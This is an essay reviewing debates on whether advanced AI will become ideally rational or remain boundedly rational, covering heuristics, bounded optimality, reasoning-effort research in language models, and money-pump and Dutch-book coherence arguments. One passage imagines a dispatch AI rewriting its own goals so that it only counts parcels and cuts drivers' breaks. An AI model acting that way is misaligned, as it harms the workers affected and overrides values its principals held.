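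He also regards it as an act of faith to believe that applying the rules of probability explicitly is best when computation is scarce, since no theorem proves it. Muehlhauser answers that finite minds do better the closer they get to the ideal, but this need not be true of every step towards it. If a planning program allows ten minutes too little for traffic and ten minutes too much for unloading, the errors cancel and its arrival times are about right. Correcting only the traffic error would make them worse.

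Goertzel used probabilistic methods alongside others in OpenCog, the AI system he was developing. It included a probabilistic reasoning engine, and its method for learning small programs favoured the simpler ones, an idea he took from Solomonoff induction. He also pointed out that someone could accept the laws of logic and probability as the right standard in principle and still doubt that using them explicitly is a good tactic.

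Goertzel also argues that pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computation compared with many other intelligent processes, so he suspects that no highly intelligent system in the real world could run on explicit goals alone. Part of such a system's behaviour would come from processes it does not deliberate about, and these might lead it away from some goals and towards others. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he compares people who think of superhuman minds as optimisers to a dog that thinks of a human as an "eating and mating power", which is partly right but misses most of what people do.

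Muehlhauser replied that systems are intelligent because they make plans to achieve their final goals, and that a superhuman one would get around any rule that hindered its plans. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his expectation about goals, and said that Muehlhauser had none for the opposite expectation. The resources that explicit goals require are only a partial obstacle to convergence, because an engineer or a training process could give a system quick habits that serve a goal it seldom consults.

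In a dialogue from the same series (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), the AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has what he calls "relative rationality", meaning it makes as much use as possible of the knowledge and resources it has. Its behavior depends on its body, initial motivation and experience as well as its design. Building logic or probability theory into the system would not guarantee correct conclusions about the world, because new evidence can overturn them.

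Muehlhauser preferred to define intelligence as the efficient use of resources to achieve goals, which covers Wang's systems and any other possible ones. He asked whether Wang thought humans were already close to a natural ceiling. The question is fair because "insufficient" covers a very wide range. A machine with a million times a person's memory and speed would still lack the resources to play perfect chess, so it would still be intelligent in Wang's sense. His definition rules out ideal rationality for any intelligent system, but gives little indication of how far short of it an advanced one would stop.

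### When a simple rule wins

According to the arguments so far, a reasoner that thinks less accepts a slightly worse answer in exchange for less work. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the stronger claim that ignoring information can lead to a better answer even when thinking takes no time or effort.

One rule he studied is called "take the best". To judge which of two cities has more people, you start with the clue that has been most reliable in the past, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, you choose it and stop. Otherwise you go on to the next clue. *Models of Bounded Rationality for Inference*, a thesis on such methods, calls this "one-reason decision making" and argues that simple minds can do well with simple algorithms if both are adapted to natural environments.

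In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take the best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 sets of real data on subjects such as school dropout rates. On the cases used to fit the two methods, regression was correct 77% of the time and take the best was correct 75% of the time. On new cases, regression fell to 68%, while take the best fell only to 71%. Take the best used 2.4 clues on average, and regression used 7.7.

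The explanation is a trade between two kinds of error. When someone estimates a fixed quantity from limited data,

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far a method's average estimate is from the truth, and variance is how much its estimates would change if it had received different data. Simple methods often have a large bias because they leave things out, while flexible methods often have a large variance because they pick up accidents in the data along with the real pattern.

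Suppose the courier firm wants to predict the average unloading time at each address. The average over all addresses is four minutes, and a typical address differs from it by one minute. Single deliveries to the same address vary much more, with a variance of 9. A program that always predicts four minutes has a bias of 1 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 1. A program that averages the past deliveries to the address has no bias, but with three deliveries on record its variance is 9/3, so its error is 3 and the cruder program predicts better. With nine records the two programs are equally accurate, and with 36 the second program's error falls to 0.25.

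More data therefore helps the complex method catch up, and an advanced AI system might have plenty. A program could do better than either method by giving the three records a quarter of the weight and the firm's overall average the rest, which would have an expected squared error of 0.75. An ideal reasoner with the same information would do something like this, so although Gigerenzer's results show that simple rules can beat complicated ones, they don't show that simple rules can beat ideal reasoning.

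To find the right weights, though, the program needs information about how much addresses tend to differ, and a firm in a new city might have none. Gigerenzer's position is strongest in cases like this. He accepts that optimisation is the right standard when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as in a lottery. But he argues that simple rules can do better than complex ones when these are unknown or when nobody can compute the best action. An advanced system might well use such rules wherever data are scarce, and doing so would not make it less rational.

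### AI as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single mind whose beliefs would have to agree. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, with limited resources and time. Together the services could do whatever a general intelligence could, including developing new services, and none would need lasting goals of its own.

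If Drexler is right, the pressure for consistency would mostly apply within each service. A translation program has to use the same word for "tenant" throughout a lease, but it does not have to be consistent with a weather program's forecast. A courier firm's route planner might list the depot's closing time as six o'clock while its customer service program lists seven. Both could work well for years, until the customer service program sends a customer to the depot after it has closed and someone compares the two. The programs' separate records are like the separate files in Cherniak's account of human memory.

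But many valuable jobs require combining services. A system that has to launch a product must reconcile the sales forecast with the factory schedule and the advertising budget, and contradictions among them could be expensive. Drexler thought people could keep this work bounded too, for instance by having AI systems propose plans for people to choose from. Whether people will want to do this depends on how much their involvement slows the work.

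### The cost of thinking and the reach of a purpose

Defenders of the ideal can reply that AI systems that are exactly as logical as is worthwhile would be optimal by Good's definition, which already accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. If they are right, the two camps would no longer disagree.

Simon considered this reply in 1955. He granted that if the benefits of a choice could be measured in the same units as the time and effort spent searching, there could be an optimal degree of persistence. But his main argument was that organisms generally do not know how much time and effort a search will take. They may also lack a common scale for the benefits, as when someone compares two jobs by salary, climate and prestige. He thought the two viewpoints were compatible, and he accepted that judging which of two decision procedures is more rational usually requires a broader standard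 that covers both. However, he doubted that the organism itself could apply such a standard.

This doubt applies less to many machines than to people. Someone who sells one house in a lifetime has little chance to learn what another week of waiting is worth. The developers of a delivery planner can run two versions of it on thousands of past mornings, record how long each version computes and how long its delivery rounds take, and keep the better one. Engineers can therefore aim directly for "as logical as is worthwhile" when tasks are frequent and measurable. Simon's seller is still the better model for rare decisions with several incomparable aims.

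Another reply is that some purposes can never be fully achieved. Once a system can deliver every parcel by noon, further reasoning adds nothing to that purpose, but it could still help a system make more scientific discoveries or outdo a rival company. Simon's own rule for adjusting the aspiration level leads to a similar result. Under that rule, a system raises its standard when it easily finds satisfactory options. A more capable system finds them more easily, so it would keep raising its standard until they became hard to find.

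The penicillin case shows that an open-ended purpose can require a lot of reasoning. The microbiologists had both facts they needed, and it made sense for them to treat mould as a nuisance in their everyday work. But for anyone looking for new medicines, the link between those facts mattered more than almost anything else they knew. A system built to make such discoveries could not confidently follow Harman's advice, because it would not know in advance which consequences were trivial. It would have to search widely among its beliefs and notice connections that nobody had asked about. It could still leave contradictions in its beliefs about football, as long as they didn't affect its work on medicine.

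## Making the best use of limited computation

The theory of bounded optimality suggests a middle view, in which advanced AI systems will come to resemble the best program their machines can run. That program may forget things, contradict itself and fail to draw most conclusions, but only where better reasoning would take more computation than the improvement is worth.

### From the best deliberation to the best program

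The idea goes back to I. J. Good's type II rationality, which weighs the value of a decision against the time and effort of deliberating. Russell and Subramanian apply this to a chess program with a time limit on each move. One part of the program looks ahead at possible positions, and another, the "metalevel", selects which positions to look at. A type II rational program looks at whichever positions lead it to the best move it could have found in time. But the metalevel has to select those positions before the program has looked at them, and selecting them perfectly could take far longer than the search itself. Good proposed a simple way to select them, which Russell and Subramanian call nearly practical but far from optimal. It is hard to see what could justify settling for a method that is far from optimal if only the current move matters.

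Their answer, in 1995, was to optimise something else. A designer doesn't control each move or each train of thought, only the program that produces them over the machine's whole working life. A crude rule for picking positions can belong to the best program if it does well over thousands of games. They define a bounded optimal program as

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

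where $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments it might face, each with a probability. $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average utility that results when $M$ runs program $l$ in those environments, and argmax picks the program with the highest $V$. The perfectly rational agent comes from almost the same formula, except that the maximum then covers every conceivable way of responding to events, including responses that no program could compute in time.

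The utility function is the designer's measure of success, and the program does not have to contain it. For example, the best program for a very small machine might be a table of stored answers.

Russell and Subramanian imagine a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. The number of programs that fit in it is 2 to the power of about 67 million. Far fewer play legal chess, and at least one of those, though nobody knows which, has the best expected score under tournament rules. A program that searched every position to the end of the game would not be the best, because it would lose on time.

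They could prove more about a simpler machine, a mail sorter that has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. It has several rules for reading addresses, and the slower rules are more accurate. If the time of the next arrival is known, the best program is the most accurate rule that finishes before it. If it is unknown, a sequence of rules can do better than a single rule, because a quick rule can provide an answer before the next letter interrupts a slower one. In one of their examples, the rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the interruption is equally likely at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The slowest rule alone finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the two quicker rules in turn gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 5-second rule alone also gives 0.25, and no program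 made from these rules does better.

In a simulation of the sorter with about six letters arriving a minute, the best sequence of rules outperformed the best single rule by about 7% on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrivals became less regular.

### A constant factor of speed

Asking for exactly the best program makes the theory delicate, since a little more memory might change the winner. Russell and Subramanian therefore borrowed a habit from computer scientists, who usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if some fixed number $k$ exists such that

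$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

for every rival program $l'$ and every $n$ above some threshold. Here $n$ measures how complex the environment is, $V^*$ is the worst result the program gets in any environment of that complexity, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster (or given $k$ times the memory). A second version of the definition uses average results instead of the worst ones.

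Suppose a delivery planner needs a computer three times as fast to match the best program on rounds of 20 stops. It meets the definition if three times the speed is still enough for 200 stops and for 2,000. If the speedup it needs instead grows to 30 times for 200 stops and 300 times for 2,000, the planner doesn't meet the definition, because no fixed speedup would be enough for rounds of every size.

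This relaxation also makes it possible to build a program that works under any deadline. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, keeping the best answer so far. Suppose it is interrupted after $t$ seconds. The first stage long enough to match a program designed for that deadline lasts less than $2t$, and all the stages up to and including it last less than $4t$ in total, so a machine four times faster would finish them before the interruption.

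The middle view is much easier to believe in this form, because developers need only get within a constant factor of the best program and can then buy faster hardware to make up the difference. But $k$ might be enormous, which would make the guarantee of little use. Even the best program for a given machine may also be far from ideal, so a program that matches it may be too.

Russell and Subramanian proved their results for very simple agents and thought that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve for more complex ones. They also noted that a learning agent may have no stable best program. If its memory is too small, it may have to keep rewriting itself as its old program becomes obsolete.

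### What a computation is worth

A program that controls its own thinking needs some way to judge whether the next step is worthwhile. Researchers call the relevant quantity the value of computation, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating:

$$\text{VOC} = E[U(\text{choice afterwards})] - U(\text{choice now}) - \text{cost}$$

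where $U$ is the expected utility of a choice and $E$ is the average over the results the computation might have.

Suppose the delivery planner has found an order of deliveries that takes 221 minutes, and it roughly estimates that a second order would take 224. A closer calculation would keep the van waiting for a minute. It has a one in four chance of showing that the second order takes 209 minutes, and otherwise will show that it takes 229. The planner would switch in the first case and keep the original order in the second, for an average of 0.25 × 209 + 0.75 × 221 = 218 minutes. The calculation saves three minutes on average and takes one, so its value is two minutes. If it could only move the estimate to between 222 and 226 minutes, no result would change the choice, and its value would be minus one minute.

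Computations can also be valuable for what they make possible later. Sorting the addresses by district does not change any route by itself, but it may make the next search quick enough to be worth running. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* describes models of planning that account for this by treating deliberation as a sequence of decisions.

If reasoning used no resources, an ideal reasoner would never have a reason to stop. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a related, widely accepted idea called Good's principle: a rational agent never turns down free information. On that view, when ignoring information seems to help, learning from it has some hidden drawback.

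### The theory applied to minds

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned bounded optimality into a way of explaining human thought. In a simplified notation, the best mental shortcut, or heuristic, for a given situation is

$$h^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \left( E[u(\text{result})] - E[\text{cost}] \right)$$

where $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that brain $B$ can carry out, $u$ is the utility of the resulting judgement or decision, and the cost is what the same time and mental capacity could have achieved elsewhere. They also define the best mind for a whole lifetime. That formula has no separate term for cost, since the world keeps changing while a person thinks and slow thinkers miss their chances anyway. A third version averages over the environments a person might be in, because nobody's experience reveals exactly which one it is.

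According to Lieder and Griffiths, people never have to solve these equations. They believe that evolution, childhood development and learning have usually produced a good heuristic by the time someone needs it for a decision. They don't expect the heuristics to be perfect, and they say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The theory is mainly a method for building models of the mind, some of which explain well-known biases as a downside of deciding quickly.

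In *Humans*, a talk for the website Edge, Griffiths explains what bounded optimality adds to Simon's "bounded rationality". Simon made clear in a letter to Gigerenzer that he left his term vague on purpose. It excludes the ideal but leaves a huge number of possible strategies, and bounded optimality narrows these to the best one. That makes it more useful for predicting what AI systems will be like, because "less than ideal" covers almost everything.

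### From a constant action to full rationality

Omohundro argued for convergence, but he also developed a very similar theory. In the slides *minds making minds*, Omohundro (2011) grants that real systems must often be irrational, "but not arbitrarily irrational". For instance, engineers don't build machines whose goal is to be wrong about the world. He therefore studies "rationally shaped" systems, the ones a perfectly rational designer would choose from a class of machines with limited time and memory. The designer can stand for evolution, an engineer or a system redesigning itself.

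The best kind of design for a machine depends on how much computation it has. A system with almost no computation can only repeat one action. That is enough in a corridor with food at the left end and electric shocks at the right, where the best policy is to keep moving left. With a little more computation, a system can respond to what it senses. On a grid with food in the middle and shocks around the edge, it can check which side of the centre it is on and step towards the food.

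The next systems do simple learning. For example, a system faced with two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities tries both for a while and then pulls only the one it believes is better. Larger systems remember particular episodes, and the next ones deliberate. Deliberation is useful when the designer knows that the system will meet one of many complicated environments but doesn't know which. The system can't store a full set of responses for each environment, so it stores a compact description of each and works out what to do once it recognises the one it is in. The remaining systems are those that manage their own reasoning, then those that can redesign themselves completely and, finally, fully rational ones, which can't be improved further.

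Each of the simpler designs is optimal in a simple enough world. In the corridor, for example, even an ideal reasoner could do no better than to keep moving left.

Omohundro compares the utility a system gains from its resources with the utility it gives up for them. On his account, a system should add intelligence until the utility gained from the next unit only equals the utility given up for it. In a simple environment, the system reaches this point early. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, has only 4,377 genes, yet billions of these bacteria live in each of us.

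He conjectures that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best mind for their resources. This is a weaker claim than saying they converge on the ideal, and much closer to Russell and Subramanian's position. Those resources may not stay fixed, though. Omohundro expects even weak systems to try to acquire more, so the long-run outcome depends on the cost of additional computing power and how much it helps.

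### How long to think

Suppose that $c$ seconds of thought about a problem are worth

$$100\left(1 - e^{-c/10}\right)$$

points, where $e$ is about 2.718 and a perfect answer would be worth 100. The first second brings in almost 10 points, and each later one is worth about a tenth less than the one before. Suppose also that every second costs $p$ points. Thinking stops being worthwhile when the next moment of thought earns only what it costs, which happens when $10e^{-c/10} = p$. At a price of 1 point per second, the system should think for 23 seconds, and its answer will be 10 points short of perfect. If the price falls to 0.1, it should think for 46 seconds and will be 1 point short.

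For a second problem, let $c$ seconds be worth

$$100\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + \ln(1 + c)}\right)$$

points, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. This curve also approaches 100, but far more slowly.

| Price per second | First problem: seconds of thought | First problem: points short of perfect | Second problem: seconds of thought | Second problem: points short of perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 10 | 8.5 | 31 |
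| 0.1 | 46 | 1 | 43 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.1 | 238 | 15 |

As computing gets cheaper, the system appears to approach the ideal on the first problem, but it stays well short on the second, even though it follows the same rule. Getting within 10 points of the ideal on the second problem would take more than two hours of computation, and getting within 1 point would take about 10<sup>43</sup> seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.

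Raising the stakes increases thinking time in the same way as lowering the penalty for each second of thought. If every point is worth ten times as much, a penalty of 1 per second works like a penalty of 0.1, and the system thinks about the first problem for 46 seconds instead of 23. It then falls 1% short of perfect instead of 10%, but the loss is the same because the problem is worth ten times as much. On the second problem, the loss grows to nearly seven times what it was, even though the system gets closer to perfect in percentage terms.

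The two main camps may therefore agree about the stopping rule and disagree only about the curve and the price of computation. People who expect near-perfect rationality may be picturing problems like the first one and very cheap computation, while those who expect "good enough" reasoning may be picturing problems like the second. I think this explains much of the dispute, but not all of it. The example assumes that the system is trying to maximise its points, which Krueger's image classifier wasn't, and that somebody knows the curve. Simon's main complaint was that organisms usually don't know it.

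### Whether anyone can find the best program

Optimising the program instead of each decision moves the hard work to whoever designs the program. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard that work can be. The paper considers a design problem with four inputs, which are the situations an organism might face, the actions open to it, a score for each action in each situation, and a class of possible mental designs with different costs. The task is to find a design with a high enough average score and a low enough cost.

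Rich and colleagues compare the search for a resource-rational mind with a puzzle called exact cover. Given 30 couriers and a list of trios who are willing to work together, the task is to choose ten trios so that every courier is in exactly one. No known method solves all such puzzles without the time required growing extremely fast as the puzzles get larger, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Rich and colleagues prove that any puzzle of this kind can be quickly translated into a search for a resource-rational mind. A fast, reliable way of finding such minds would therefore solve all the puzzles quickly too.

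The proof still holds if the standard is lowered from "best" to "good enough", and it also applies to Gigerenzer's toolbox of simple rules. The objection therefore does not favor those who expect AI to satisfice. The ideal reasoner is easier to design, since a short program can compare every action in every possible situation, but it would take far too long to run.

Lieder and Griffiths attribute much of the design work to evolution. But evolution is a kind of random search, and Rich and colleagues argue that random search faces the same limits as other computation. Van Rooij and her collaborators had already argued against two similar defences. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue that if a theory says people compute something intractable, adding that they use heuristics does not solve the problem. In *Rational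 analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, Wright and van Rooij reject the claim that people only behave as if they did the calculation.

These results cover every problem that could arise, and the problems that do arise may be easier. Rich and colleagues speculate that the world is "friendly" and tends to present tasks that minds can solve. Russell and Subramanian also proved that learning can get close to the best program in some simple cases. If each learned rule is within 1 point of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within half a point, the finished program will very probably be within 2 points of the best one.

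So the objection defeats the confident claim that AI systems will end up with the best program for their hardware, but not the weaker prediction that they will be about as good as the search that produced them. That search can be very large, because a developer can use months of computing to find a program once and then run it billions of times.

A system that decides how long to think could first calculate whether that decision is worth making, and so on without end, but in practice the regress ends quickly. Suppose the delivery planner takes two milliseconds to count the stops and choose between a short search and a long one. Calculating first whether to count the stops could save at most those two milliseconds, plus any gain from a better choice of search, and a designer can test once and for all whether that gain is worth having.

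A fixed rule still needs the right information. Russell and Subramanian found that their program for unknown deadlines could not, in general, stop at the right time without some information about how much is lost by delay. In some settings they gave it a target quality at which to stop, which they called an "aspiration level", Simon's term.

### Costs chosen after the fact

A different worry is that the theory can explain anything. Working on the first problem above for 5 seconds is optimal if the reasoner loses about 6 points per second, and working on it for a minute is optimal if the reasoner loses about 0.025 points per second. An outsider who can't observe this penalty can always find a value that makes the behaviour look rational. The procedure that Lieder and Griffiths recommend is open to this suspicion, because when a model's predictions fail, researchers revise their assumptions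 about the problem or the mind's limits and try again.

They do allow an analysis to fail. If researchers have made a reasonable attempt to model the limits from the available evidence and people still depart from the predictions, the analysis may stop there. Setting a fixed penalty for thinking time also produces testable predictions. On the first problem, multiplying the stakes by ten should add 23 seconds of thought, whatever the penalty, provided it was low enough that the reasoner was already thinking at the original stakes. If it adds three seconds or three minutes, either the curve or the theory is wrong.

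The objection is even weaker for computers, because their owners can measure running time and electricity directly. The value of a user's waiting time is still a matter of judgement, but a researcher can state a figure for it before the test.

### Rationing effort in language models

Language models have turned this theory into a practical problem. Many write long chains of reasoning before answering, and their providers charge for every token (a word or piece of a word). Some also let users choose the model's level of effort. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces research on this extra computation back to bounded optimality and to Russell's earlier work with Eric Wefald on the value of computation.

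Current models do not allocate their reasoning effort well. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail to ration effort across questions. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking as a failure of resource-rational control, because a model should keep reasoning only while the expected benefit outweighs the resources used. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested commercial and open models on four benchmarks. On tasks that a model could solve at every effort level, its average cost at higher levels was up to 42 times higher than at the lowest.

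The right amount of computation is hard to set in advance because a short question may need a long proof. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that models could not reliably pick an effort level from the task description alone. *MetaCtrl* therefore adds a controller that keeps reassessing the model's reasoning as it proceeds, without retraining the model.

*PORA* (2026) comes closer to measuring the value of computation itself. It runs an agent twice from the same point in a task, with a different limit on reasoning each time, and uses the same policy afterward. The difference in results shows the value of the higher limit at that point, and the agent uses this difference to learn when to reason more.

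Several problems may also have to share one token budget. Suppose a model has 1,000 tokens for three problems that need 100, 400 and 5,000. It should solve the first two and skip the third, but it can only do this if it can predict how many tokens each one needs. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) first trained models to make such predictions and decide whether a problem was worth attempting, then applied reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve how the models used a fixed budget. Scores rose on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming. The largest gain, in mathematics, was 417% over the best competing method on the same underlying model, which suggests that the competing method scored very low under a tight budget.

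Deciding what to think about can be worth the computation it uses in longer tasks too. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave agents an explicit step for choosing what work to do next and tested it with three frontier models on four benchmarks. Agents with this step did better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. They also kept improving over budget ranges where agents without it often levelled off.

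A much cruder method, "naïve laddering", also did well in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. It starts at the lowest effort and moves up only when an answer fails a correctness check. For every model and benchmark, it succeeded at least as often as always using top effort, and its median cost was lower when the user's waiting time was included. Suppose low effort costs $1 and solves 70% of tasks, while top effort costs $20. Trying low effort first costs 1 + 0.3 × 20 = $7 on average. If low effort solved only 2% of tasks, the average would be $20.60, so starting at top effort would be cheaper.

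Laddering is a form of Simon's satisficing, since it accepts the first answer that passes a check. The curves above always rise with more thought, but in the same tests, higher effort sometimes failed on tasks that lower effort had solved. An ideal reasoner would never lose a right answer by thinking longer. Laddering avoids this fault by keeping early successes, but it needs a reliable check to recognise them. A programmer can often run the code to see whether it works, whereas someone who asks for legal advice may not find out for years whether it was sound.

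## Whether inconsistency costs enough to be eliminated

Systems that ration their computing also have to decide which of their own faults to repair. Omohundro expected inconsistency to be among the first, because inconsistent preferences and beliefs waste resources and let rivals exploit the system. People who argue this way usually rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and on money-pump and Dutch-book arguments. These establish different things, and none of them shows how much a real agent would lose by being inconsistent.

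### One theorem and two arguments

The theorem is about preferences over gambles with known odds. Its "order" condition combines completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two gambles or treat them as equally good, with transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. An agent meets these two conditions, together with continuity and independence, if and only if it ranks gambles by their expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023, published under the name EJT), the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that nothing in this result concerns losses, rivals or exploitation.

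In a money pump argument, an agent loses money by acting on inconsistent preferences. Suppose a courier prefers the north round to the harbour round, the harbour round to the airport round, and the airport round to the north round, and will pay 1 unit to swap any round for one she prefers. She starts with the north round. A colleague who knows her preferences offers her the airport round, then the harbour round, then the north round again. She accepts each offer and ends up with her original round and 3 fewer units. If she starts with 99 units and never notices the pattern, her colleague can repeat the cycle 33 times, until she has no units left.

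This assumes that she judges each swap by itself. Suppose instead she knows that she will get at most three offers and that they will stop once she refuses one. When she has the airport round, she can see that accepting the second offer would lead her to accept the third, leaving her with the north round and 3 units less than she started with. She would rather keep the airport round, so she refuses the second offer, having paid 1 unit for a round she likes better than her first.

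Philosophers have designed money pumps that work even on agents with foresight. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) finds arguments that agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence can suffer a guaranteed loss, but no such argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some outcome, a penny to avoid a 1% chance, and so on for ever smaller chances. That is odd, but each penny does reduce the risk a little. Bales imagines an AI system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. A swindler who offered to prevent such suffering for £100 might still get nothing, because the system would consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 could do more elsewhere.

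Dutch book arguments show how inconsistent beliefs can lead to a certain loss. Suppose a forecaster has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation, and treats her credences as fair prices. She pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the claim is true, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends 1.10 and gets back 1, losing 0.10 whether or not the claim is true. If her credences added up to 0.9, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 0.90 and collect 1.

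Such a set of bets exists if and only if the agent's credences break the rules of probability. The argument assumes that the forecaster will buy or sell bets at her prices, and that buying the first ticket does not change what she will pay for the second. It also does not constrain her preferences, as Thornley notes, so someone with coherent probabilities could still have the courier's circular tastes.

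### Whether a real agent would pay

Most people with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 would correct them on seeing the two tickets side by side. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh accept that an AI system could turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser, but give four reasons why many might not.

A system that reformed itself to remove inconsistencies would get only part of the benefit, because limited computation would leave it only approximately rational. It might still gain a lot by fixing one preference cycle that causes large losses and leaving everything else alone.

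Removing its inconsistencies may also endanger what a system values now. A maximiser will sacrifice anything outside its utility function for the smallest gain in expected utility. Suppose a dispatch system values punctual parcels and, less explicitly, drivers' rest, but writes itself a utility function that covers only parcels. It would then cut the drivers' breaks and have no reason to restore them. A system that understands itself poorly might therefore prefer to stay as it is. The danger is much smaller if the system understands itself well, or if it makes a small repair instead of rewriting all its goals.

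Their third reason is that losses in practice may be small. People buy pointless extended warranties, but they seldom lose money repeatedly to the same trick. An ideal maximiser would not accept even a small avoidable loss, but a system that isn't one yet has no reason to apply that standard. But the loss depends heavily on how much is bet. If the forecaster stakes 10 units once a month, she loses 12 units a year. A trading program that made a million one-unit bets a day with the same credences would lose 100,000 units a day, so its owner would soon fix it.

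Members of a group may agree to give up individual rationality to keep the group together. Armstrong and his colleagues think the pressure to become more rational is strongest where competition is fierce, because rivals are then most likely to exploit a weakness.

Even fierce competition doesn't always remove inconsistency. Bales gives the example of a three-member company board. Two members may prefer plan X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z, and two may prefer Z to X, so majority voting gives the board a circular preference even if each member is consistent. Many boards vote this way even though their companies face fierce competition. Bales infers that exploitation seldom hurts them much or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Boards have some protection because an outsider usually can't make them reopen a decision the next day, but engineers could give an AI system similar protection.

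To exploit an inconsistency deliberately, an adversary has to know about it, want to exploit it and be able to. If the inconsistent preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, the adversary needs access to the mineral. Bales also points out that people usually take advantage of each other in other ways. Fraudsters lie, skilled investors understand the market better than the people they trade with, and states threaten force. Even a perfectly coherent system would be vulnerable to all of these. Its developers might protect it better by teaching it more about finance than by removing the last cycles from its preferences.

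A system with circular preferences might not choose a successor without them. Suppose the courier could design her own replacement. If it keeps her first two preferences and is transitive, it must prefer the north round to the airport round. It will then pay to swap the airport round for the north round, which she considers worse. Bales makes this point about an AI system that trains its successor. In the "51 is prime" example, by contrast, the designer had no reason to pass on its fault.

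Greater intelligence may also make consistency harder to achieve, because a system that notices more distinctions has more preferences to reconcile. For example, increasing the number of routes from three to 100 increases the number of pairs to compare from three to 4,950. Bales offers this only as a reason for caution. Overall, he thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation would probably outweigh the benefits. He finds it more plausible that advanced systems will come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, particularly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

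In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig examined existing research for evidence that incoherent decisions have bad consequences. One kind of incoherence they considered is a patient's reacting differently to a 90% success rate than to a 10% failure rate for the same operation. *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?*, a summary of the research, reports Gigerenzer's conclusions that the findings do not support the usual assumption that incoherence is harmful, and that a definition of rationality should take context into account. For example, the patient's reaction may be sensible if the doctor mentions failure first as a subtle warning.

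Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) separately measured the consistency and accuracy of people's beliefs about PSA testing, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. They found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss. They also found that men's beliefs about the pros and cons of the test did not explain whether they said they had taken it. If people's decisions don't follow from their stated probabilities, inconsistencies in those probabilities can't do much harm. They could do more harm in a program that calculates every decision from its probabilities, which limits how far the result extends to machines.

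### What a utility function can explain

Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that even if advanced systems become maximisers of expected utility, we could infer nothing from this alone about how they will behave, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function gives 1 to exactly those twitches at those moments and 0 to everything else. The courier may also be maximising utility, if she enjoys variety and thinks moving through all three rounds is well worth 3 units.

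Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals. Katja Grace of AI Impacts looks for that connection inside the agent, where conflicting preferences may produce a sequence of actions that an observer can still explain as coherent. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple is more likely to drive off once they settle the argument.

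Her other example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less access than the original $5 bought. If the program values gym access and money but weighs them differently in each comparison, its own preference for money gives it a reason to change. An observer could instead suppose that the program enjoys accepting offers.

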